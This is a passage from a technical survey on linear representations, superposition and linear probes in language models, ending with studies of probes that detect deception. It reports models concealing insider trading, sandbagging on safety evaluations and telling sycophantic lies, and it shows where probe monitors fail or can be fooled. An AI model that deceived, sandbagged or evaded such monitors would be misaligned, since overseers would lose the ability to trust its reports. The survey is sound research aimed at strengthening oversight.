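Here z_i is how strongly concept i is present in the text, and a_i is the concept's representation vector. The second claim, linear accessibility, is that each concept also has a probe vector b_i for which b_i·x differs from z_i by less than a tolerance ε.

The second claim follows from the first when the vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible in a layer with more concepts than dimensions. Many writers nonetheless treat the second claim as a consequence of the first. Elhage and colleagues, for example, argue that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", because a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step.

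A concept's representation vector and probe vector can point in different directions. In the earlier example, truth is stored along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature along (1, 1), and the probe vector (1, −1) reads truth because it is orthogonal to (1, 1). In general, each probe vector b_i must be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of all the other concepts, but the representation vectors can be close together. Garg and colleagues construct an arrangement in which linear probes can read every concept, even though any two representation vectors can have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 and each concept's representation and probe vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. A small angle between two concepts' representation vectors therefore doesn't show that their probes will confuse them. The arrangement requires vectors about three times as long as usual and many more dimensions.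 If all the vectors have length 1 and the tolerance is very small, a concept's two vectors must nearly coincide and different concepts must be nearly orthogonal.

### Five concepts in two dimensions

Superposition means storing more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced it in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually all present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, and their vectors pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

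The pentagon shows how superposition can make a linear probe fail. Suppose each concept is either on (1) or off (0), and each probe uses its concept's own direction. If only one concept is on, its probe scores 1, the probes for its two neighbours score 0.31, and the other two score −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies all five concepts correctly.

With two concepts on, the probes break down. If both neighbours of a concept are on and the concept itself is off, its probe gives 0.62. If the concept is on together with one of the two on the far side of the pentagon, its probe gives only 0.19. The contribution of other concepts to a probe's score is called interference:

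b_i·x = z_i(b_i·a_i) + Σ z_j(b_i·a_j), summed over all j other than i

No other line would separate the cases either. When both neighbours are on and the concept is off, the activation lies along the concept's own direction, 0.62 from the origin. The concept is also off at the origin, where everything is off. Two activations have the concept on together with a far one, and the midpoint between them lies along the same direction, 0.19 from the origin. This midpoint falls between the two "off" points, so the convex hulls of the "on" and "off" activations overlap.

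A non-linear decoder could still read every concept, because the 16 combinations of at most two concepts all produce different activations. The pentagon therefore satisfies linear representation exactly but violates linear accessibility.

### How many dimensions are enough

Suppose a layer stores m concepts, of which at most k are present in any one text, with values between −1 and 1. If any decoder is allowed, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. Of all the sets of concept values that would produce the activation, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

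For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k²·log m dimensions are enough. The proof chooses the vectors at random:

1. Give each concept a vector with d entries, each +1/√d or −1/√d by coin toss, and use the same vector as its probe. Every vector then has length 1, so a concept on its own produces the correct score.
2. Suppose the dot product of any two vectors is smaller than ε/k in size. A text contains at most k concepts, each with a value of at most 1 in size, so they cause a total interference below ε.
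3. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of d coin tosses that count as +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, it exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2).
4. There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most m²·e^(−dμ²/2).

Setting μ = ε/k and this last probability equal to δ gives

d = (2k²/ε²) · (2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

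For a million concepts, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula gives about 6,400 dimensions if at most five concepts are present at once and about 25,800 if at most ten are. The failure probability applies only to the random drawing of the vectors. If the draw succeeds, the probes work on every text with at most k concepts.

Adding concepts requires few extra dimensions, because the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of m. With five concepts present at once, doubling the dimensions from 6,400 to 12,900 raises the number of concepts from a million to about ten trillion. But doubling the number of concepts present in one text requires four times as many dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees that linear probes can read a million concepts only if no text contains more than three of them.

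### Why no arrangement does much better

Garg and colleagues also prove that any arrangement of vectors, random or not, needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions. When m is much larger than k, this differs from the number sufficient for random vectors mainly by a factor of log k, so other arrangements can't use far fewer dimensions.

The proof starts from an m-by-m table of all the dot products b_i·a_j, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. Because the vectors have only d entries, the table has rank at most d, so d suitably chosen rows determine all the others. Noga Alon showed in 2003 that a table with ones on its diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) concepts contains a pair in which one concept contributes more than ε/k to the other's probe.

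A second step shows that many of these pairs involve the same probe. In a graph with a point for each concept and a line between every two that interfere this strongly, every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains at least one line. By Turán's theorem, such a graph has so many lines that some probe receives strong interference from at least 2k concepts. At least k of these push its score in the same direction. A text containing only k of those concepts moves the score by more than ε, even though the probe's own concept is absent.

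The same order of dimensions is necessary for yes/no concepts, where a probe only has to score texts that contain its concept above a threshold and all other texts below it. If each probe is scaled so that its own concept, alone in a text, scores 1, the threshold must be below 1. When the layer has too few dimensions, some probe has k other concepts that each add more than 1/k to its score, so a text with all k of them scores above 1 and crosses the threshold without containing the probe's concept. If the interference is negative, a similar set of concepts can keep a text that does contain the probe's concept below the threshold. Adding a bias or passing the score through an increasing function doesn't help, because neither changes how the texts rank. With a tolerance of 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 works, so the figures of 6,400 and 25,800 dimensions are also sufficient for yes/no concepts.

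### What this means for one concept

If a layer has too few dimensions, the lower bound implies that at least one concept has a probe that fails on at least one possible text. The bound doesn't identify the concept, so it can't show that a probe for deception must fail. A layer could use one dimension only for deception and represent every other concept in the remaining dimensions. The other concepts would then not interfere with deception, and they would have only one dimension fewer to share.

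In the toy networks, the two most important features each got their own dimension when features often occurred together. We don't know whether deception is important in this sense for a language model. Training rewards the model for predicting text and completing tasks, not for helping whoever monitors it.

The missing constants also make the lower bound less informative about any particular model. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between linear and non-linear decoding with a million concepts (m), 100 of them present at once (k). Without constants, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for non-linear decoding and 20,000 for linear probes, and a typical model width of 4,096 falls between the two. The gap is real, but neither number is a prediction of the width a model needs. For these values, the lower bound for graded concepts applies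 only if the error tolerance is above 2.2, and a probe that always outputs zero is never wrong by more than 1. Garg and colleagues state the yes/no version for k below √m, which would cover this example, but their proof needs m to exceed about 4k³, which is four million here.

### Most inputs need far fewer dimensions

A text that happens to combine the k worst concepts for some probe may never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, therefore asks how many dimensions are enough for one fixed set of concepts, chosen without regard to their directions. If the vectors point in random directions and there is no other noise, the answer is

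d = (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

The requirement now grows with k instead of k². In the worst case, all k contributions to a probe's score are as large as possible and have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to k. With random signs, they mostly cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √k. In 6,400 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.0125 in size. Five of these with random signs usually add up to about 0.03, far below the tolerance of 0.5.

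The table compares the two guarantees for a million concepts, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01.

| Concepts present at once | Dimensions sufficient for every text | Dimensions sufficient for one fixed set of concepts, 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,400 | 760 |
| 10 | 25,800 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 103,000 | 3,100 |
| 100 | 2.6 million | 15,300 |

In 4,096 dimensions, the second guarantee allows 26 concepts at once instead of three. Vompa checked this kind of calculation with simulated layers of 64 to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. The measured failure rate got closer to the rate predicted by a normal approximation as failures became rarer.

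The second guarantee requires all million probes to be right at the same time, but a monitor may need only one. By the same argument, the chance that a single probe has an error above ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2k). In 4,096 dimensions with 100 concepts present, this bound is about 1.2%. So if deception has a random direction relative to the other concepts, crowding alone should rarely make its probe fail.

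That condition is doubtful for deception. Role-play, persuasion, fiction and secrecy are related to deception, and a model may store them in related directions. Ten concepts that each have a dot product of 0.1 with the probe can together raise its score by 1, as much as deception itself does. Someone searching for prompts that fool the probe also doesn't choose concepts at random, so the worst-case bound is the relevant one there.

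### When familiar concepts meet in new combinations

Superposition can also make a probe look better than it is if the training data contain only some combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example in which each input contains two of three concepts. The training data pair the first with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pair the first with the third. A line in the two-dimensional activation space can fit the training pairs well but fail on the new pair.

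They tested this in larger simulations by withholding some combinations of concepts during training. For up to 500 concepts, linear probes were about 83% accurate on the withheld combinations. Sparse coding, which learns a dictionary of vectors from the data and then looks for a few that add up to each activation, reached 92%. When given the true vectors, sparse coding was about 97% accurate even for 10,000 concepts, so the activations still contained the information that the linear probes missed. When it had to learn the vectors and there were many concepts, it was less accurate than linear probes because it learned a poor dictionary.

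Sparse coding's advantage almost vanished on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, where it averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight text-classification tasks and linear probes on the raw activations averaged 95.6%. These tasks don't withhold any combinations of concepts from training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of natural text that does. The number of concepts in a real layer and the number present at once are also unknown, so nobody can yet place a given model in the table above.

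### Probe accuracy in wider models

More dimensions should leave more room for each concept, and *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) tests this roughly. Its linear probes use last-layer activations at a prompt's last token to classify short descriptions of events, such as getting a message from a crush or a friend failing to turn up, as evoking positive or negative emotion. The test set contains emotions missing from the training set. The probes were clearly more accurate in models with more than 2,000 dimensions than in narrower ones.

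Plots of the activations along their two main directions of variation showed a similar pattern. In the last layer, positive and negative prompts formed separate clusters in models with more than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped in narrower ones. In the third layer, they overlapped at every width. However, such plots can miss a linear boundary. In the same paper, harmful and harmless prompts in one Gemma model overlapped along the first two directions but separated once the third was included.

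The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that width was the cause. The models came from different families, and the wider ones also had more parameters and probably better training, so they may simply be better at recognizing emotion. The theorems also don't predict a sudden change near 2,000 dimensions. A better experiment would vary the width while keeping the training data and the model's ability about equal, and would probe for deception or harmful intent.

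### Circles and other shapes

Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for these with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined the activations within each group. The days of the week and the months each formed a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

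Under one definition, a multi-dimensional feature is genuine only if no rotation or shift splits it into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude can form a plane, but they are two features if they vary independently. Dog breeds that never occur together also split into separate features. A circle of weekdays can't be split in either way, because the position along one axis limits the position along the other.

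Engels and colleagues altered the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that both models use the circles to add days to a weekday or months to a month.

This refutes the claim that every concept is a single direction, but it is consistent with linear representation in Garg and colleagues' sense. A point at angle θ on a circle is cos θ times one fixed vector plus sin θ times another, so the activation is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Engels and colleagues accept this reading and revise the superposition hypothesis so that an activation is a sum of many low-dimensional features, each in its own nearly orthogonal subspace. A more serious exception comes from a recurrent network, an older kind of language model. According to the survey, it encodes a token's position in concentric shells, so the information is in the distance from the centre rather than the direction.

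### What correlated concepts explain

Months may form a circle simply because of which words appear together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* with a network trained only on which words occur in the same passage. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and listed which of them appeared in each passage. They then trained the network to compress these lists into far fewer dimensions and reconstruct them.

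January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the months formed a circle in both the raw word counts and the network's weights. Words with related meanings also clustered together. Features in the earlier toy networks occurred independently, so the best arrangement kept them apart. When words are correlated, interference can help, as when "December" raises the score for "Christmas", which is usually correct.

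The word "Beatles" is an extreme case. The network barely reconstructs it when it is the only word on the list, but does much better when the band members' names are also on it. The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of passages containing "Beatles".

These results explain much, but not all, of the geometry that looked like evidence against simple superposition. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which every pair of cities occurred together equally often. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because the task required their coordinates. The weekday circles in language models could come from how often the words occur together, from what the task requires, or from both.

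The word experiment also shows that a linear decoder can read common words but fail on rarer ones. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half of the variation in whether a word was present for each of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words met this criterion only with a non-linear decoder. If language models are similar, a probe for a rare concept such as deliberate deception would face more interference than one for sentiment. It might also rely on other concepts that usually appear with deception, and so miss deception in an unfamiliar setting. This is only a possibility, because a network trained on word lists is very different from a language model.

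### Do concepts have fixed building blocks?

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if activations are sums of concept vectors, then under certain conditions only one efficient set of vectors exists. Each text must involve at most K concepts, the vectors must be spread out well enough to tell such combinations apart, and the texts must richly cover every combination of K concepts. Any other set of the same size that reproduces all the activations exactly needs more than K vectors for some text, and a smaller set needs at least 2K for some text. A larger set may also need only K vectors per text, but never fewer. They call the concepts in the efficient set atomic features.

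Sparse autoencoders seem to contradict this theory, because they find different features when trained at different sizes, and a broad feature in a small one can split into narrower features in a larger one. Peng and colleagues show that under their assumptions, autoencoders of increasing size should recover more and more of the atomic features, starting with the most common. This gives predictions that they could test on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector:

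- Features in small autoencoders should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the features found with a dictionary of roughly 4,000 vectors had a match in all five larger dictionaries, up to 131,000 vectors.
- Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text should share features. Between 26% and 59% matched, compared with mostly 0% and at most 15% for the main directions of variation in the data.
- Broad features that disappear by splitting should return in still larger autoencoders. This happened in some cases, in tests with word prefixes, places and species.

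These predictions are risky because many researchers expected the opposite, so they support the hypothesis better than another successful probe would. They don't establish that every feature is atomic, since 30% of the features in the first test had no such match. The theory also requires only that some decoder, possibly a non-linear one, can recover the features, so a linear probe might be unable to read deception even if it were an atomic feature.

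### Why a probe's score says little about the hypothesis

A successful probe is weak evidence that a network represents a concept linearly, because linear probes can also read concepts from untrained networks. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They passed two hidden numbers through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small network. When the network had random weights and about 100 dimensions, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. A wide enough random network computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth target.

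They also suggest running the test in reverse, predicting the activations from the concepts. In networks with 1,024 dimensions, the two numbers explained 99% of the variation in the activations after training with a penalty on large weights, 78% after training without one, and about 20% with random weights. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect in all three cases.

Real image models fell in between. In DINOv3, a widely used vision model, linear probes explained 88% of the variation in where people and animals stood in a drawing. With random weights, they explained 33%, or 66% with a better choice of penalty. The positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's activations, compared with 2% when the weights were random. An ordinary probe score therefore understates what training added.

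A low reverse score alone, though, is no reason to distrust a deception probe used for monitoring. Kutluozen and colleagues test whether a chosen set of concepts dominates the activations, which is a much stronger claim than that the concepts are linearly represented. If a layer held a million concepts in superposition, each one would account for little of the layer's variation. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had better probes and lower reverse scores, as one would expect if they stored more concepts.

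A failed probe is weak evidence against the hypothesis. In the pentagon example, each of the five concepts has a fixed vector, yet no linear probe reads any of them reliably once two are on. A probe may also fail because the researcher chose a label that doesn't match what the model stores, as with black and white pieces in Othello.

A non-linear probe can at least show whether the information is there. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before the model starts its answer to predict whether it will succeed. On one such task, for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network 0.76. But when the probes instead predicted the success rate as a number, the neural network lost more accuracy at high reasoning than the linear probe did. A better score from a non-linear probe also doesn't show that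 the model stores the concept non-linearly, since a non-linear decoder would also outperform a linear one on the pentagon, where the concepts are stored linearly.

The survey therefore proposes stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, concept and dataset at a time, with a maximum error fixed in advance. It treats the model's use of the representation as a separate claim, which researchers have to test by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. This test is needed because a result can stay readable after the model has moved on to other steps, as with the Boolean expressions discussed earlier. For deception, the hypothesis might be that a linear probe on layer 20 of a named model misclassifies at most 5% of a given set of lies and honest answers. An experiment could refute that, but the refutation would provide little evidence about layer 25 or other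 kinds of lies.

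## How well do linear probes detect deception, and why do they fail on new data?

The best-known evidence that linear probes can detect deception comes from Apollo Research. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings meant to be realistic, including one where the model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

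The training data were much simpler. One training set contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, a design Bajwa and Poesio later reused. The other consists of responses to short role-playing scenarios. On the test settings, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses exceeded it, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

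A probe that had learned only the wording of simple instructed lies would not be expected to rank reports about insider trading so well, so the result is good evidence that instructed lies and these reports have something in common in this model. The detection rates are less secure than the rankings, because the threshold correction by Cooney and colleagues lowers the rates but cannot affect the rankings. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call probes promising for future monitoring but judge their current performance insufficient as a robust defence.

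Later researchers changed the model, the style of the text or the kind of lie, and often found rankings close to chance or worse.

### Truth directions and the size of the model

Earlier work on truth had the same mixture of success and failure. Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of true and false statements along the directions in which they varied most. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, while those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. A probe that reads the first direction would rank false statements in the second set above true ones. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated along a common direction.

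One explanation for such reversals is that the model represents both truth and a second feature that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. For example, "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" both pair two closely associated words, but only the first is true. A probe fitted only to affirmative statements can rely on that association, and adding negated statements to the training data improved accuracy on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes fitted to both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, even though the two topics have little in common except that statements about them can be true.

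In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) studied how probe accuracy depends on model size. They had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write arguments for the right or the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and fitted probes to the activations at the last token to tell the two apart. Accuracy was near chance for 1.5-billion-parameter models, 70–80% for ordinary models with 7 billion or more, and above 90% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. The best layer was usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that a model told to argue for a wrong answer may not be deceiving anyone in the sense that matters.

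*Rift* (2026) nevertheless reports a perfect score for a probe on a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Trained on lies about one subject, the probe detected lies about two others with an AUROC of 1. But all the subjects used the same prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Transfer between topics is weak evidence that a probe detects deception if the rest of the text stays the same.

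Boxo and colleagues also tried to count the directions that encode deception. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for one 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for two larger ones. The number of rounds depends partly on how the classifier chooses its weights, so it doesn't show that the larger models have 100 separate representations of deception. By the equal-means theorem, removing the single direction between the two class means would leave a linear probe with nothing to gain on the data used to compute those means. Logistic regression usually finds a different direction, so each round removes only part of the difference between the means.

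### Three explanations for a failed transfer

When a probe fails on a new dataset, there are three plausible explanations. The activations on that dataset may contain no linear signal for deception. The signal may exist but lie along a different direction for each kind of deception. Or the different kinds may share a direction that the probe did not learn because its training data were too narrow.

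An example shows which experiments can distinguish them. Let y be +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer. Suppose the activations for one kind of lie and its honest counterparts are (c·y, y, 0), and those for a second kind are (c·y, 0, y). The first number is a shared deception feature of strength c, and the second and third each respond to only one kind of lie. Each number also includes independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.5.

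A difference-of-means probe fitted to k such kinds in equal amounts points along (c, 1/k, …, 1/k). On a kind it has never seen, only the shared feature helps, while the noise in all the weighted numbers still counts. Its AUROC there is

Φ(√2 · c² / (0.5 · √(c² + 1/k)))

| Experiment | Shared feature (c = 0.5) | No shared feature (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on one kind, test on the same kind | 0.999 | 0.998 |
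| Fit on one kind, test on another | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Fit on two kinds together, test on both | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Fit on ten kinds, test on an eleventh | 0.88 | 0.50 |

A high score in the first row rules out the explanation that there is no linear signal, because without one even a fresh probe fitted to the new kind of deception would fail. A high score in the third row does not show that two kinds of lie have anything in common, because a single probe can detect both almost perfectly by adding their separate directions together. The last test is the best one. The researcher leaves a whole kind of deception out of the training set and checks whether the score on it rises as the set covers more of the other kinds.

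An AUROC far below 0.5 fits neither column because it requires a feature that occurs with lying in the training data and with honesty in the test data, such as the association between a city and its country.

### When only the style changes

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested four accounts of how the Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, might encode deception:

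- Deception is a single direction, so a probe from one dataset should work on the others.
- It occupies a subspace of several dimensions.
- It fills a convex cone, so different lies point in different directions within a common range.
- The probe reads only the model's uncertainty about the next token, which might be higher when it lies.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the original data, which were factual questions with instructions to be honest or to lie. Kumar then tested the probes with the style changed in eight ways, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and sarcasm. According to the summary of Kumar's results, the mean AUROC across these styles was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

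Adding four of the styles to the training data almost removed the problem. On the other four styles, the mean AUROC was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. The activations for these styles therefore contained a linear signal that a probe could find by training on other styles. This is the clearest case of a failure caused by narrow training data, and it shows that the larger model's greater fragility was not an inevitable result of its size.

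Uncertainty explained little of the probe's performance. Its correlation with the probe's score was at most 0.454 in absolute value, and removing the part of the activations predictable from uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

The evidence against a single direction needs more care. Kumar reduced the activations to their k main directions of variation before fitting a probe.

| Directions kept | Lowest AUROC of the four models | Highest AUROC |
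|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.997 |

The first row is compatible with the single-direction account, although Kumar takes it as a rejection. A linear probe on ten components combines them into one score w·x, so it also uses a single direction in the original space. The first row shows only that this direction isn't the one along which the activations vary most. A permutation test found no significant subspace for individual datasets either, and Kumar concludes that the signal is spread over many features that are each too weak to stand out. Even if so, a given dataset could still have one good direction.

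Transfer between datasets is better evidence against one universal direction. Kumar tested whether transfer was poor because each dataset had a different best layer. Using the target dataset's best layer did not help in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, where AUROC still fell short by 0.336 and 0.425, respectively. Different kinds of deception may have different directions, but the training data could also have been too narrow, since Kumar changed the layer without broadening the data. A convex cone could also produce uneven transfer, but Kumar's main findings do not establish whether there is one.

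In the factual-question dataset, 29–41% of the responses labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. The probe's nearly perfect score must therefore come largely from the instruction to lie. Recovery across styles shows that the probe can recognise an instruction to deceive in pirate talk, but not that it would recognise a lie nobody had requested.

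### From role-play to sandbagging

In August 2026 a researcher reused Apollo's response texts on five smaller open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher trained each probe on one of three datasets (role-play, insider trading or sandbagging) and tested it on the other two. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but the average across the 30 transfers to another dataset was 0.468.

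The average hides a striking reversal. Probes fitted to role-play consistently ranked honest responses above sandbagging ones:

| Model family | Parameters | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.186 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.273 |

Without these five values, the other 25 average about 0.52, so transfer was still close to chance. Reversing the probe's sign would raise the five scores to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong.

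Newly trained probes separated honest from sandbagging responses with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model, so a missing signal cannot explain the reversal. Unrelated directions for the two kinds of deception cannot explain it either, because they would give AUROCs scattered around 0.5. Some feature must therefore point in opposite directions in role-play and sandbagging. Format is an obvious candidate, because the role-play dataset contains free dialogue while the sandbagging dataset contains structured multiple-choice answers.

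A follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct replaced every sandbagging response with a short template sentence that varied only in the answer it named. When the probe averaged over the whole response, its AUROC rose from 0.221 to 0.428. The AUROC of a separate probe fitted to the last four tokens fell from 0.577 to 0.385. So the reversal depends on which tokens the probe averages. The template removed each response's reasoning as well as changing its format, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of format.

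The fresh probes' high scores are also less informative than they look, because a probe could score well on these sandbagging data by recognising hazardous subject matter. A score based only on which collection each question came from had an AUROC of 0.946. The next section examines this problem of coinciding labels.

These tests don't refute Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' result on the 70-billion-parameter model, because the smaller models read text that the larger model had written and so had not chosen to deceive anyone. The reversal also varies between studies of the same small model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but their ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the August test. They read a deeper layer and prepared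 the activations differently, so neither result alone shows how probes perform on this model in general.

### Flattery and reversed expectations

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative evidence on whether different kinds of lie share a direction. The paper uses true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. It also introduces two datasets of less ordinary lies and uses the insider-trading, sandbagging and role-play settings. Its main model is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Apollo had also used.

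For the first new dataset, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with an invented biography of a user who had relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to match the user's, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. In the control, the question and biography were the same, but the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original one.

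In the second dataset, true and false statements followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies, because a user who gives that instruction expects falsehoods. This definition is unusual, but it separates whether a statement is true from whether it matches what the user expects.

Probes fitted to any of the five types of statement worked well on the other four and on some of the deception settings. Their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two new datasets. A probe fitted to the reversed-expectation data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, as expected, since the labels in that data were the opposite of truth.

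When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe to all the datasets together, it did about as well on each dataset as the best probe fitted to a single dataset. A linear signal therefore exists, but it may not be one general direction, because a joint probe can add separate directions together, as in the example with two kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues take the result as evidence of a general direction that the individual datasets failed to reveal. But they also suggest that their probe may have combined separate directions, to explain why moving activations along the general direction made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while most of the specific directions made it better.

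The transfer among the five types of statement is stronger evidence for a shared feature, because each probe was trained on only one type. For sycophancy, the evidence better supports a mostly separate direction. Ying and colleagues also removed the directions that worked on several datasets and trained new probes on the remaining activations. Each new probe was accurate on its own dataset but near chance on the others, so dataset-specific directions exist alongside any shared ones.

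Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to increase the separation. Before this training, probes for ordinary truth (without the ethics statements) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.59 in the smaller model and 0.62 in the larger one. A probe may therefore need refitting after its model is trained further, even if the layer and the definition of a lie stay the same.

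Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in AUROC from one dataset to another. A version that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary explained 98%. Those activations varied in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so two probes' weights can differ along thousands of directions with little effect on their scores. Unlike the geometric markers discussed earlier, this measure needs a probe already fitted to the new dataset, so a developer could use it to help explain a failure but not to predict one in advance.

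### Probes for one kind of deception

If different kinds of deception have different directions, developers could fit a probe for each. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tried this with Apollo's paired instructions in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). They first fitted 2,000 probes to Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

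They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

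The last row is an upper limit because it reports the best of many scores, with no separate data used to choose among them. Natarajan and colleagues tested whether the choice carries over to held-out data by selecting the best probe on half of each dataset and ranking all 16 on the other half. The selected probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

A developer would have to choose a probe before seeing any labelled examples. To address this situation, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each kind of deception. The probe matched to the kind of deception ranked among the best three in eight of the 16 cases, compared with about three cases expected by chance, and it beat the original probe in 12. Targeting a probe to the kind of deception therefore helps, but not reliably.

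Six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, were close to duplicates, with an average correlation of 0.85 between their scores. The counterfeiting probe's scores were less correlated with the others. A modest number of directions, each covering several kinds of deception, would explain this better than one universal direction or 16 separate ones.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whom the prompt tells to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. When the model answers an awkward question truthfully, the original probe flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly does not. This error would explain why the original probe's AUROC was only 0.374 on a set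 of lies about known facts from the MASK benchmark. A probe for pressured dishonesty scored 0.697 on the same set.

Probes trained directly on each of the ten test datasets had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. The activations therefore contained a linear signal for the labels, but probes trained with even the best-matched instructions recovered only part of it. Some of the rest may come from peculiarities of each dataset, which a monitor would be better off ignoring.

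### Choosing components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars instead kept the role-play training data and restricted what the probe could read. They reduced the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, then looked for a small subset that transferred to new data. In the insider-trading data, they distinguished the model's initial report to its manager from its later answer to the manager's questions.

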